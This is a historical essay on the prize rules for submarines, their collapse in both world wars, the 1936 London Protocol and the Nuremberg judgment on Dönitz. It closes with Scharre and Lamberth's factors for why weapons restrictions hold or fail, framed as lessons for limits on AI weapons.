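# The rules on submarine warfare, their wartime collapse, and the lesson drawn for limits on AI weapons

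## What the prize rules required and how they broke down in the First World War

The prize rules, also called cruiser rules, were customary rules that required a warship to stop and search a merchant ship and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. From 1914 to 1945 governments tried to hold submarines to these rules. In both world wars the effort ended in unrestricted submarine warfare, in which submarines sank merchant ships without warning and without providing for the people aboard.

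People who debate AI weapons cite the submarine rules because governments kept submarines and tried to regulate how their forces used them. A rule requiring human control over AI weapons would take the same approach. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a paper on which military uses of AI governments could realistically restrict, lists the submarine rules among the failures, alongside limits on bombing cities.

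### The rules and the bargain behind them

A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but its captain had to follow set steps with a merchant ship. He first ordered the ship to halt, with a warning shot if necessary, then sent a party across to inspect her papers and cargo. This procedure, called visit and search, established whether the ship was enemy or neutral and whether she carried contraband, roughly meaning goods of military use. If he found grounds for seizure, he could take ship and cargo as a prize, normally by putting some of his own sailors aboard to sail her to a friendly port. In certain circumstances he could sink her instead, but only after he had provided for the safety of the people on board. The historian John Abbatiello, in 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Prize Law*, lists three acceptable ways to do this: taking them onto the warship, sending them to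 port with the prize crew, or putting them in lifeboats close to land. A crew that persistently refused to stop, or fought back, lost this protection, and governments kept that exception when they restated the rules in 1930 and 1936.

Scharre and Lamberth describe the compromise behind the prize rules, which let a navy attack goods that supplied an enemy's war effort but treated the merchant sailors carrying them as noncombatants. The rules suited surface warships, whose armour and guns let them approach a suspicious steamer in relative safety, as Gay (2026) points out in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats*.

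A submarine of 1914 had trouble with every step the prize rules required. Giving a warning revealed its position, and concealment was its only real protection. To stop and search a ship, it had to surface, where ramming or a few shells could sink it. Mark Karau notes in *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* (1914-1918-online) that the early German boats carried such light guns that even a lightly armed merchant ship could outgun them. Diving offered only a slow escape, since even the larger boats of 1917 made about eight knots underwater, compared with seventeen on the surface. A submarine could rarely spare men for a prize crew and had no room for prisoners, so it had to leave a ship's crew and passengers in lifeboats, which satisfied the rules only near land.

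The French Admiral Aube foresaw the difficulty in 1886. In a passage quoted in the Naval War College's *Submarine Warfare* (1937), a lecture for American officers, he imagined a torpedo boat with fourteen men aboard meeting an enemy liner with several hundred. If the boat's captain hailed the liner, Aube wrote, it would destroy his boat. The captain would therefore follow the liner unseen until nightfall, sink it with everyone aboard, and sail on with a clear conscience.

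Diplomats did not agree on any limits on submarines before the war. At the Hague conference of 1899, Russia proposed a ban. Britain, Germany, Japan, Italy and Denmark were willing to join if everyone did, according to the Naval War College lecture, but France objected that submarines protected weak countries against strong ones, and the proposal failed. Scharre and Lamberth add that many delegates expected submarines to be useful only for coastal defence because of their short range. In 1907 the powers met again and codified much of the law of naval war without mentioning submarines. A Belgian delegate recalled the Russian proposal with regret, but nobody took it up. As late as 1913, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, said he did not believe a civilised power would ever use submarines to sink merchant ships, according to the Naval Submarine League.

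### From compliance to the war zone

German commanders could still follow the rules, and in the first months of the war they did. In October 1914 the crew of U-17 stopped the British steamer *Glitra* off Norway, boarded her and examined her papers before sinking her. According to *U-Boats*, a research paper from the Friends of the Canadian War Museum, German submarines had sunk ten merchant ships, totalling 20,000 tons, and eight warships by the end of that year, while five submarines had been lost. The merchant tonnage was trivial, largely because the navy was using its submarines against warships. In a note of February 1915, now among the papers of the American Office of the Historian, the German government told Washington that it had so far kept scrupulously to the law of naval war, even where this hurt its military interests.

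By then the British blockade had changed the debate in Berlin. Britain had declared the whole North Sea a military area in November 1914, and the Royal Navy severely restricted German trade from a distance. Gay explains that Germans believed British restrictions on neutral shipping already broke international law, and that Germany should not keep obeying it alone. The naval staff wanted to respond with submarines. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg resisted for some weeks because he feared the reaction of neutral countries, but the navy prevailed in January 1915. On 4 February Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. From 18 February its submarines would destroy every enemy merchant ship they found there, even when they could not save the people aboard. Neutral ships would enter at their own risk, because British ships had begun flying neutral flags.

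Scharre and Lamberth hold Britain partly responsible for what followed, but the dates only partly support this. The Admiralty began arming merchant ships in 1913. Churchill assured Parliament that the guns were for defence against other armed merchantmen, and the British ambassador told Washington that the ships would never fire first. The Admiralty ordered ships to use those guns against submarines only after the German declaration. According to the Naval War College lecture, it told masters on 10 February 1915 to ram a submarine if they could not escape it, and on 25 February to fire on sight. American officials saw the second order only in December, when the German foreign office gave them a copy. Britain also sent out Q-ships, armed vessels disguised as freighters, whose crews waited for a U-boat to come close before raising the British flag and uncovering their guns. These measures made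 it far more dangerous for a U-boat to surface and give a warning, in the same weeks that the German government stopped requiring it.

Arming merchant ships also weakened the legal case for protecting them. The prize rules protected merchant sailors because they did not fight. A freighter with a gun, and orders to fire it at any submarine that came near, was hard to describe as a noncombatant, yet Britain still claimed that status for it.

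On 22 February 1915 the United States, the most powerful neutral, sent Britain and Germany the same note, proposing that neither use submarines against merchant ships except to enforce visit and search. An early American outline of the deal, in the files of the Office of the Historian, also covered floating mines, the misuse of neutral flags and food for Germany. Scharre and Lamberth's account, in which Germany agreed and Britain refused, is generous to Germany, which set conditions. The Spectator (1915) reported on 6 March that Germany wanted British merchant ships to give up their guns and false flags, and wanted Britain to let in food, fodder and industrial raw materials. Letting those goods through would have left the blockade of little use. Britain replied on 13 March, in a message that the American ambassador Page telegraphed home, that the Germans did not appear ready to stop sinking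 British merchant ships at all. Britain added that submarines could not effectively follow the traditional rules, and the German navy would have agreed.

### The pledges

The first campaign began with about thirty operational submarines, which sank roughly two ships a day. On 7 May 1915 U-20 torpedoed the British liner *Lusitania* off Ireland, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. Berlin pointed out that she was carrying contraband, but under the prize rules that justified only seizing the cargo or sinking the ship after a search, not killing the passengers. Washington protested that submarines could not in practice attack commerce without disregarding humanity, because they could not examine a ship properly and could only leave the people aboard in small boats.

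The lawyers Borchard and Lage later argued, in a passage quoted in the Naval War College lecture, that by insisting on visit and search even for the ships of countries at war, the United States was in effect proposing to cripple the submarine as a weapon against trade. Officials in Washington also considered a softer position. A draft paragraph for a note to Germany, published by the Office of the Historian, offered to discuss changing the rules to suit submarines, provided that lives and neutral property stayed safe.

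Still, American pressure led Germany to restrict its submarines. In June 1915 the German government quietly ordered its commanders to leave large passenger steamers alone. On 19 August U-24 sank another liner, the *Arabic*, killing three Americans, and Washington threatened to break off relations. In September the German ambassador promised that submarines would warn passenger steamers and provide for those aboard before sinking them, so long as the ships did not resist or flee. The German navy moved its main effort to the Mediterranean, where there were few Americans, and followed prize rules in the North Sea.

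Early in 1916 the German naval staff had more submarines and again wanted to use them. It also had a better legal argument than before, which carried some weight in Washington. In January Secretary of State Robert Lansing wrote to President Woodrow Wilson that it was unreasonable to expect a submarine to warn an armed ship and face near-certain destruction, and asked how its commander could tell armed ships from unarmed ones without taking the same risk. The United States proposed that merchant ships give up their guns and submarines keep to the rules. The proposal failed, and Germany announced that it would treat armed merchant ships as warships. From 1 March, with 52 submarines, it allowed attacks without warning but ordered commanders to spare liners. In two months Germany sank 143 ships and lost four submarines.

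On 24 March, however, a U-boat commander mistook the French passenger steamer *Sussex* for a minelayer and torpedoed her, killing about fifty people. Wilson told Congress that he would break off relations with Germany unless it abandoned its methods of submarine warfare. Germany gave way in its note of 4 May 1916, known as the *Sussex* pledge. It promised to search merchant ships before sinking them and to provide for the safety of everyone on board, on condition that the United States make Britain respect the law too. Washington accepted the pledge but rejected the condition. Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who commanded the High Seas Fleet, recalled his U-boats in disgust.

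In the waters around Britain, German submarines either followed prize rules or stayed away for roughly fifteen of the twenty-four months between February 1915 and February 1917. They held back because Germany feared that the United States would enter the war. Reciprocity, the restraint that lasts because each side expects the other to answer a violation in kind, had little to do with it. Germany's restraint could last only while its leaders thought American entry would do them more harm than the submarines could do them good. *Germany agrees to limit its submarine warfare* (HISTORY.com, 2009) recounts that James Gerard, the American ambassador in Berlin, predicted that ruthless submarine warfare would return by about February or March 1917.

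### What restricted warfare looked like

Submarine commanders also observed the restrictions unevenly. Hurd (1929), in *The Merchant Navy*, the British official history, writes that commanders increasingly ignored the prize rules in the last months of 1916. The British Naval Staff later reconstructed the cruises of January 1917, the final month under restrictions, boat by boat, and found mixed behaviour. U-57 stopped a Norwegian steamer and let her go. The Naval Staff concluded that the same submarine then torpedoed a plainly marked Belgian relief ship in clear weather, and one man survived. A week after releasing the Norwegian steamer, U-57 put a prize crew on an Italian ore carrier, kept it there through a gale, and sank the carrier only after transferring her crew to a Dutch ship.

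U-53 took the crew of a Spanish steamer on board, towed their boats towards land and left them. The next day it towed a second Spanish crew only a short way through snow and a heavy sea, and two men died of cold before help came. It had also torpedoed a Dutch steamer at night without warning. Arming merchant ships worked as the Admiralty had hoped. The *Deseado* and the *Foyle* fired back and got away, while the unarmed *Manchester Inventor* and *Tabasco* were sunk.

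Submarines therefore had only a partial capacity to comply, meaning the ability to obey a restriction in combat and still use the weapon effectively. A commander who met an unarmed ship in decent weather, with no patrol nearby, could follow most of the old procedure, though some did not bother. Those who did still hardly met its final requirement if they left people in open boats far from land.

The restricted campaign was not a military failure either. Hurd puts world shipping losses at 108,855 tons in June 1916 and about 340,000 tons a month from October to December. The German navy credited its submarines with sinking about 400,000 tons a month by the end of the year.

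### The decision of January 1917

In a memorandum of 22 December to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the German naval staff, argued for dropping the restrictions. He estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain. Without restrictions, he expected German submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million in five months. Fear would also keep at least two fifths of the 3 million tons of neutral shipping in port, removing another 1.2 million. Britain would then have lost 4.2 million tons, or 39 per cent, and he predicted it would sue for peace within five months, before the harvest of 1917. Five more months of restricted warfare, at 400,000 tons a month, would remove only 2 million tons, about 18 per cent, which he thought Britain could bear.

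The gap between the two plans is 2.2 million tons, and more than half of it consists of ships that would be frightened away rather than sunk. Holtzendorff called panic and fear an essential condition of success, and wanted the campaign to start the moment Germany announced it so that neutrals had no time to prepare. He wrote almost nothing about the danger to a submarine on the surface, which explains much of why commanders resented the rules and broke them. The government abandoned the rules because it was promised a quick victory, to be won partly through terror.

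Holtzendorff accepted that unrestricted submarine warfare would lead to a break with the United States. He argued that a lack of ships would keep American troops from crossing in any numbers, and that Britain would give in before they mattered. Karl Helfferich, the interior secretary, had repeatedly attacked the navy's figures, and Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg had held the admirals off, with interruptions, for two years. Bethmann Hollweg gave way at a conference at Pless on 9 January 1917. The campaign opened on 1 February with more than a hundred boats, of which about thirty were on patrol at any time.

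In the unrestricted campaign of 1917, German submarines sank 520,412 tons of shipping in February, 564,497 in March and 860,334 in April. Germany lost only nine boats in those three months, according to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare, and the number of ships sunk for each boat lost rose from 53 in February to 167 in April. The figure works out at about 36 for March and April 1916, when commanders could attack without warning but had to spare liners. In 1914, under the full prize rules, it was two merchant ships for each boat lost. The rules were not the only difference, since the fleet had more than tripled and the early boats had mostly hunted warships, but it must have been obvious to commanders that firing from under water was much safer.

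Britain did not sue for peace. Herwig shows in *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* that the German navy predicted sinkings accurately for six months but was wrong about their consequences almost throughout. The British stretched their wheat with other flour, ploughed up grassland and gave grain priority in ships' holds; four ships a day could carry all the grain the country needed. The government also imposed convoys over the Royal Navy's objections. In the last four months of 1917, submarines sank 0.7 per cent of British ships sailing in convoy on the main ocean routes and 7 per cent of those sailing alone, according to figures held by the Naval History and Heritage Command.

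The United States broke off relations with Germany on 3 February 1917 and declared war on 6 April. Its army was slow to arrive, as Holtzendorff had predicted, and 225,000 Americans had landed in France by the end of the year. But by the summer of 1918 half a million were at the front and 10,000 more were landing every day. Admiral Hermann Bauer, who had commanded German submarines during the war, counted twelve nations that declared war on Germany in response to the campaign. The German submarine service lost 5,249 men, half its strength. Under the peace treaty Germany surrendered its remaining submarines and gave up the right to build new ones, while the victors kept their own.

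## The 1936 London Protocol, its collapse and the Nuremberg judgment

The victors of 1918 argued for the next eighteen years over whether to ban submarines. Britain called for abolition at the Versailles peace conference, at Washington in 1921–22, again in 1925, and at the London conferences of 1930 and 1936, according to the Naval Submarine League. Each attempt failed, and governments settled for the prize rules because countries that meant to keep their submarines would still agree to them.

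### Why governments restated the rules

At the Washington conference the British delegate, Lord Lee, called the submarine a weapon of murder and piracy and said his country had no selfish motive. But in 1927 the British director of naval intelligence explained Britain's position by saying that it had more to fear from submarines than any other power. According to Mallison and Mallison's *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, France, Italy, Japan and the United States condemned what Germany had done but wanted to keep submarines. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, read out a report that predicted the American people would bring down any administration that tried to approve unlimited submarine warfare.

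With abolition blocked, the American delegate Elihu Root proposed rules. Submarines would have to follow the rules of visit and search like other warships, and a submarine that could not do so would have to let the merchant ship go. Anyone who broke the rules, even under orders, would face trial as if for piracy. The Italian delegate Carlo Schanzer asked for a definition of a merchant ship. Root replied that no term in international law had been better understood, and that defining it would only cause confusion.

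France refused to ratify the 1922 treaty, the other signatories also held back, and it never took effect. A New Zealand newspaper explained in 1937, in an article kept by Papers Past, that the powers would soon have accepted a bare declaration of the rules, and that the treaty's other provisions had caused it to fail. In 1930 the same five countries agreed on Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty, which was much closer to a bare declaration. It had no piracy clause and no longer spelled out the duty to let a ship go.

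Most of the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936, but Article 22 had no time limit. On 6 November 1936 the five powers signed the London Protocol, which repeated the article word for word and invited other countries to join. In March, William Phillips, the acting American secretary of state, had said its purpose was to bring more countries under rules that already bound the United States, Britain and Japan.

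Germany was the first to accept the invitation, on 23 November. Its negotiators had already said they would accept the rules whether or not every other power did, according to Hansard (1935). They said this during the talks that led to the Anglo-German naval agreement of June 1935, which let Germany have submarines again. Germany had barely begun to rebuild its submarine fleet, so the promise required it to give up little. Another 34 states joined within a year or two.

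### What the Protocol required

George Grafton Wilson printed the Protocol's text with a short commentary in *The Submarine and Place of Safety*, an editorial written after war had broken out again in Europe. The Protocol's opening words describe what follows as "established rules of international law", so the signatories were claiming to restate existing law rather than making a bargain among themselves.

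The Protocol's first paragraph held submarines to the same rules as surface warships in their treatment of merchant ships. In 1915 American officials had considered changing the law to suit submarines, and this paragraph ruled that out.

The second paragraph barred a warship from sinking a merchant vessel, or leaving it unable to sail, without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. It kept the two customary exceptions, for ships that persistently refused to stop after a proper summons and ships that actively resisted visit or search. Both depend on how the ship behaves once a warship tries to stop it, so a submarine that attacked without warning could hardly rely on either.

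Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if nearby land, or another vessel able to pick people up, ensured the safety of those aboard in the sea and weather at the time. Wilson thought even the deck of the attacking warship would not qualify, and a submarine hardly could. His test was that passengers and crew should face no more risk to their lives than aboard their own ship, though they might be less comfortable. By that standard, a submarine alone in mid-ocean could almost never sink a ship lawfully.

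Schanzer's question remained open. The jurists who drafted the text in 1930 noted that "merchant vessel" did not include a ship that took part in hostilities in a way that made it lose its immunity, but their note did not list the acts that would have this effect. The Protocol did not prohibit merchant ships from carrying guns or using radios.

Some naval writers doubted the rule from the start. A January 1932 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Proceedings* pointed out that a lone submarine would gain nothing by summoning and searching a ship, since it could not then lawfully sink her. But the writer objected mainly that Article 22 was too permissive. Under the older law, a warship could use force to stop a merchant ship that fled, but flight alone did not justify sinking her with everyone aboard. Article 22's exception for ships that refused to stop seemed to allow such a sinking, and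 the writer wanted the article's second paragraph struck out in 1936.

Hyman Rickover, who later built up the American nuclear submarine fleet, raised a different objection in 1935, arguing that the treaty gave armed and unarmed merchant ships equal immunity, which made the rules impracticable for submarines. He predicted that navies would ignore the treaty, and HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a book review, calls this prediction correct.

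### Germany's steps to unrestricted attack

Britain declared war on 3 September 1939. That afternoon the German naval staff told its submarines in the Atlantic to fight merchant shipping under prize regulations, which Germany had copied almost word for word from the Protocol. In Order No. 2, issued the same day, Hitler applied this restriction only "for the time being" and told the navy to prepare to intensify the campaign, as far as announcing danger zones. Both orders are recorded in the Office of Naval Intelligence's *War Diary of the German Naval Staff* (1948), a translation of the captured German record.

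That evening U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, which was carrying about 1,100 passengers, many of them American. The submarine's commander had mistaken her for an armed auxiliary cruiser. The German naval staff dismissed the news the next morning as a British atrocity story because it believed its nearest boat was at least seventy miles away. Shortly after midnight Hitler banned attacks on any passenger ship, even one under escort. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, later admitted that U-30's log had been falsified for political reasons.

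Hitler held back because he hoped that France, and then perhaps Britain, would accept the conquest of Poland, and because he wanted the United States to stay neutral. For a few days German commanders even had orders not to stop French merchant ships. On 5 September the naval staff learned from intercepted radio traffic that a submarine had sunk the British steamer *Bosnia* only after her crew was rescued.

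The restrictions were then lifted one by one. The dates below come from the Nuremberg judgment, as reproduced by PHDN, and from the Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, a condensed report by three American officers who attended the trial.

| Date | What German submarines could now attack without warning |
|---|---|
| 21 September 1939 | Any ship, neutral or not, sailing without lights at night in the English Channel |
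| 24 September | Ships that used their radios when summoned; soon afterwards, ships that did so on sighting a submarine |
| 17 October | All enemy merchant ships, though not yet passenger liners |
| 29 October | Passenger ships under escort |
| 17 November | Armed passenger liners |
| 1 January 1940 | Greek ships around the British Isles, and ships of every nationality in part of the Bristol Channel |
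| 6 January | All ships in a defined area of the North Sea |
| 18 January | All ships near enemy coasts where Germany could pretend that a mine had sunk them, except American, Italian, Japanese and Soviet ships |

Germany had also warned neutral countries on 24 November that it could no longer guarantee their ships' safety around the British Isles and the French coast. The warning covered much the same waters the United States had closed to its own merchant ships.

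Dönitz defended each step as an answer to British conduct, and his argument had some merit for attacks on British ships. A British Admiralty handbook of 1938 allowed merchant captains to fire first once the enemy had adopted a policy of sinking without warning. Soon after war broke out, the Admiralty began arming merchant ships and ordered them to radio the position of any submarine they sighted. On 1 October it announced that it had told them to ram submarines if possible. The radio reports had no real equivalent in the arguments of 1915. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning could now expect the ship to report the submarine's position to the British navy, and the defence argued that such ships had become part of British naval intelligence.

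Still, the order of 17 October assumed that British ships would resist, while the Protocol's exception covered only ships that actually did. British measures also don't explain the attacks on neutral ships in January. Submarine captains near the coasts had orders to fire only when nobody would see the torpedo's wake, and to fake their logs so that Germany could tell neutral governments that the ships had hit mines. The American officers thought that this deception weakened Dönitz's claim to have been retaliating lawfully. The list of exempted countries also suggests that, as in 1915, Germany was most careful with neutrals it could not risk provoking.

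### The orders against rescue

Around the turn of the year Dönitz issued Standing Order 154, which told commanders not to pick up survivors or concern themselves with a merchant ship's boats. "Weather conditions and the distance to land play no part," he wrote, although under the Protocol almost exactly those conditions decided whether a lifeboat was a place of safety.

Commanders did not always obey. On 12 September 1942 U-156 torpedoed the *Laconia*, a British troopship in the South Atlantic carrying about 1,800 Italian prisoners of war and also British soldiers, women and children. Werner Hartenstein, the submarine's captain, heard Italians calling for help and began taking people aboard. He broadcast an uncoded appeal, promising not to attack any ship that came to help. Dönitz sent other submarines, which took on survivors and towed lifeboats. On 16 September an American bomber from Ascension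 Island attacked U-156 while it was towing boats and displaying a Red Cross flag. Mallison and Mallison regard that attack as a war crime on its face.

The next day Dönitz sent all his commanders what became known as the *Laconia* order. It forbade any attempt at rescue, including righting capsized lifeboats or handing over food and water, but kept in force an instruction to capture captains and chief engineers. It also said that rescue ran counter to "the destruction of enemy ships and crews". The bombing explains why Dönitz wanted his submarines ready to dive, but not why the order referred to destroying crews, which neither he nor his chief witness could account for at his trial. By then Germany had an interest in killing merchant seamen, because the Allies would find them harder to replace if recruits were frightened off. In May 1942 Dönitz had told Hitler that a new magnetic torpedo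 would sink ships so fast that most of the crew would die.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

At 5:52 p.m. Washington time on the day of the Pearl Harbor attack, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". The United States had declared war on Germany in 1917 after German submarines waged the same kind of warfare. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) reconstructed the year of planning behind Stark's order and showed that it was not improvised in revenge.

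In December 1940 an American war plan allowed the Pacific and Asiatic fleet commanders to declare "strategical areas" and keep merchant ships out of them. American forces could capture ships that entered but could not yet sink them. In February 1941 Stark told Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, that he could assume the Japanese military controlled all merchant shipping in those areas, which removed the ships' protection as neutrals or civilians. By September Stark and his chief planner, Rear Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, had decided to authorise unrestricted warfare as soon as war began, without waiting for a Japanese violation to retaliate against. Turner told Hart in October that permission would come within a week of the outbreak of war, and on 27 November Stark promised that it would come as soon as war broke out.

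Japan sank an unarmed American merchant ship, the *Cynthia Olson*, within minutes of the attack on Pearl Harbor, but Holwitt thinks Washington probably did not know this when Stark gave his order. Reciprocity therefore had no chance to work. Holwitt argues that the admirals acted for strategic reasons, because Japan could not fight without imported supplies, and that Germany's campaign had made unrestricted warfare seem more permissible. He found no record that they consulted the navy secretary or President Roosevelt. HistoryNet's reviewer accepts this but doubts that Roosevelt knew nothing, because he followed small details of naval business and liked to be able to deny things.

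By the end of the war American submarines had sunk 1,113 Japanese merchant ships, totalling 4,779,902 tons. Japan had started the war with about 6.3 million tons. Of its 122,000 merchant sailors, 27,000 died, and the loss of food imports helped cause widespread malnutrition in Japan. The campaign worked far better than either German one, partly because Japan could not replace its ships and did not begin systematic convoys until March 1944.

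The American navy never changed its rules to match its conduct. Under its legal instructions, reissued in April 1944, submarines were still bound by Article 22, and commanders had no other limits to follow. When Slade Cutter, one of the leading American submarine captains, asked whether he had to sink fishing boats, Admiral Charles Lockwood told him to let his conscience be his guide. Cutter stopped sinking them, but other captains continued. In January 1943, Dudley Morton of the USS *Wahoo* had his crew fire on survivors of a Japanese transport. He thought they were Japanese troops, but many were Indian prisoners of war. His superiors took no action against him. Holwitt attributes the shooting to the decision to drop the old rules without writing new ones.

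### The judgment on Dönitz

Dönitz, who became head of the German navy in 1943, stood trial at Nuremberg before a tribunal of the four main Allied powers. The charges included waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 Protocol. The judges divided this charge into several questions and reached differing conclusions on them.

The Nuremberg judges said that "in the actual circumstances of this case" they were not prepared to hold Dönitz guilty for submarine attacks on British armed merchant ships. They noted that Britain had armed the ships, provided escorts, and ordered crews to report submarines by radio and ram them if possible.

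The judges found that Dönitz had violated the Protocol in his treatment of neutral ships in the declared zones. They reasoned that the governments that negotiated the 1922, 1930 and 1936 agreements had made no exception for such zones, even though they knew that Germany and Britain had both used them in the First World War.

The judges held that the evidence did not prove with the required certainty that Dönitz had ordered his crews to kill survivors, though they said his orders were ambiguous and deserved "the strongest censure". They did find him in breach over the failure to rescue survivors. His lawyers had argued that a submarine's own security came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges replied that this might be so, but that a commander who could not rescue the people aboard a merchant ship was not allowed to sink it and had to let it pass. Root's 1922 draft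 had stated this rule. The Protocol did not state it outright, but the judges inferred it from its ban on sinking a ship before the people aboard were safe.

Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, had meanwhile obtained written answers from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes the defence as saying it wanted to show that the American navy had interpreted the London rules exactly as the German navy had. Nimitz confirmed that from the first day of the war his submarines had attacked merchant ships without warning, except for hospital ships and vessels under safe conduct. The submarines generally did not rescue survivors if this put them at undue risk or kept them from their mission. He added that Japanese merchant ships were usually armed and attacked submarines whenever they could.

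The tribunal did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of submarine law. It cited Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. It sentenced him to ten years in prison for waging aggressive war and for war crimes.

The Nuremberg court found that Dönitz had broken the rules on both neutral ships and rescue, but declined to punish him for things the Allies had also done. Its acquittal covered attacks on armed British ships in particular circumstances, and it did not rule that a submarine could sink an unarmed enemy merchant ship on sight. The common claim that the court declared unrestricted submarine warfare lawful is therefore wrong.

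Mallison and Mallison criticise the finding on neutral ships. They argue that most neutral vessels in the Atlantic zones were in practice working for Britain, which from the summer of 1940 denied port facilities to any ship without a British warrant. This is a serious argument about the later years of the war, but Germany authorised attacks on neutral ships in January 1940, months before the warrant scheme began.

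Courts punished the killing of survivors much more harshly. A British military court sentenced Heinz Eck, the captain of U-852, and two of his officers to death for spending about five hours attacking survivors and wreckage from the Greek steamer *Peleus* with machine guns and grenades. No American faced trial for shooting at Japanese survivors.

### The Protocol's standing today

The London Protocol is still in force. The Red Cross treaty entry, as reproduced in lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), lists 53 parties. Lawyers disagree about how much it protects. Robert Tucker, in a study for the Naval War College, took "merchant vessel" in its ordinary sense and concluded that Germany, Japan and the United States had all disregarded the Protocol. Mallison and Mallison exclude from the term any ship integrated into a country's war effort. Their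 reading fits the drafters' 1930 note and the way navies behaved, but under it the Protocol would protect very few ships in a major war.

The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a restatement of the law of naval war by a non-governmental group of legal and naval experts, takes a position between these two. As Holwitt describes it, the manual confirms that the Protocol still applies and holds submarines to the same rules as surface ships. An enemy merchant ship becomes a lawful target if it carries troops, sails in a warship's convoy, refuses to stop, carries weapons that could damage a warship, or otherwise contributes effectively to military action, for instance by transporting military materials. The drafters included armed ships because they thought it impossible to tell offensive guns from defensive ones. The rules for neutral ships are similar but omit the clause on weapons.

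The manual thus provides much of the definition that Root refused to write in 1922. An unarmed ship with an ordinary cargo is still formally protected, but Holwitt doubts that the commander of a nuclear submarine would give up stealth to stop and search it. He also notes that Nimitz expected the United States to wage unrestricted submarine warfare again in any future naval war.

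## Why weapons restrictions hold or fail, according to Scharre and Maas

By 1939 some forty states had accepted the submarine rules, but Germany began lifting them within weeks of going to war, and the United States set them aside within hours of entering it. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, explains such failures by comparing which restrictions survived across many weapons. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, studies how new technology affects the law meant to govern it.

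### Scharre's factors

Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) is about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In it, he argued that whether a ban succeeds depends largely on three things: how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it seems to armed forces, and how many countries have to cooperate. Scharre and Lamberth expanded this list in 2022, building on the work of two law professors.

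Sean Watts identified six characteristics that affect whether a weapon can be regulated: its effectiveness, its novelty, how widely forces have deployed it, whether military hospitals can treat the wounds, how far it disrupts the existing order, and its notoriety. Rebecca Crootof, who studied only bans, listed eight factors. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes needless suffering or cannot be aimed at soldiers alone, and less likely if it has proved useful or does something no other weapon can. The other four factors are the clarity of the ban, earlier regulation, public pressure, and how many and which states join. Crootof added that earlier regulation helps only until technology makes the weapon more useful, which is roughly what happened to the prize rules. Both scholars treated effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

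Scharre and Lamberth group these ideas under desirability and feasibility. Desirability is the balance between a weapon's military value and its perceived horribleness. A weapon can seem horrible because of the injuries it causes, the danger it poses to civilians or the threat it poses to stability. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they give such an advantage. Gas is also useful, since it forces soldiers to wear masks that hamper their breathing, sight and aim, but most governments have given it up, partly because they expect an enemy to retaliate with gas.

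Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether armed forces can comply, whether each side can verify what the other is doing, and how many states must take part. On clarity, Scharre and Lamberth draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies can cooperate without talking if they share a focal point, a line simple enough for both to recognise and keep. "No gas" is such a line, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

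Scharre and Maas give little weight to whether a restriction is legally binding, since states have broken binding treaties while respecting informal understandings. In their view, states keep to a restriction in wartime because of reciprocity or their own sense of what is proper. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas would stop binding them if an enemy broke it.

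The table applies these factors to the submarine rules, gas in the Second World War and the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. Some of the scores are inferences from the history, not judgements by Scharre and Lamberth.

| Factor | Submarine rules | Poison gas | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, above all for a navy too weak to win on the surface | Moderate | Limited, because forces may still dazzle an enemy temporarily |
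| Perceived horribleness | High when passengers drowned, lower for attacks on cargo | High, with ancient taboos on poison behind it | High, although killing the same soldier is lawful |
| Clarity | Low: it turned on resistance, weather and the meaning of "merchant vessel" | High | High |
| Capacity to comply | Low for a submarine attacking trade | High: leaders could keep stocks away from the front | High |
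| Verification | Mixed: sinkings became known, but their causes could be disguised | Fairly easy once someone used it | No formal inspections |
| States needed | Few | The main belligerents | Any state able to build one |

The submarine rules did badly on military value, clarity and capacity to comply, and each weakness made the others worse. A captain had to judge whether a ship was resisting and whether her lifeboats could reach land, so he could easily find grounds for an attack he already wanted to make. The number of states was not the obstacle, since only a handful of navies mattered and all of them had agreed.

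The comparison with gas supports this account, though imperfectly. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread gas, but the restriction failed in the First World War, when Germany released gas from canisters instead. The broader rule of "no gas" held between the main European enemies in the Second World War, which fits the argument for simple rules. But by then armies had also learned that gas had not broken the stalemate in the trenches, so its military value had fallen as the rule became clearer.

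The ban on blinding lasers is weaker evidence about whether a rule will hold when a government thinks breaking it could win a war. The ban is clear, and many militaries that could build the weapon have not fielded it, but they lose little by obeying.

### Would a complete ban have held?

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that submarine arms control might have succeeded if governments had banned submarines entirely. They find that complete bans have mostly worked, while rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances have failed as states at war began using it against forbidden targets.

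Land mines are a better test of this than submarines, because governments tried both limits on use and a complete ban. A protocol to a 1980 convention required armies to keep mines away from towns or to mark and fence the minefields. Many armies ignored it, and by the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Governments then negotiated the complete ban of 1997, which Scharre and Lamberth consider largely successful. They concede that its drafters put complicated exceptions into the definitions, so the ban is less simple than it looks.

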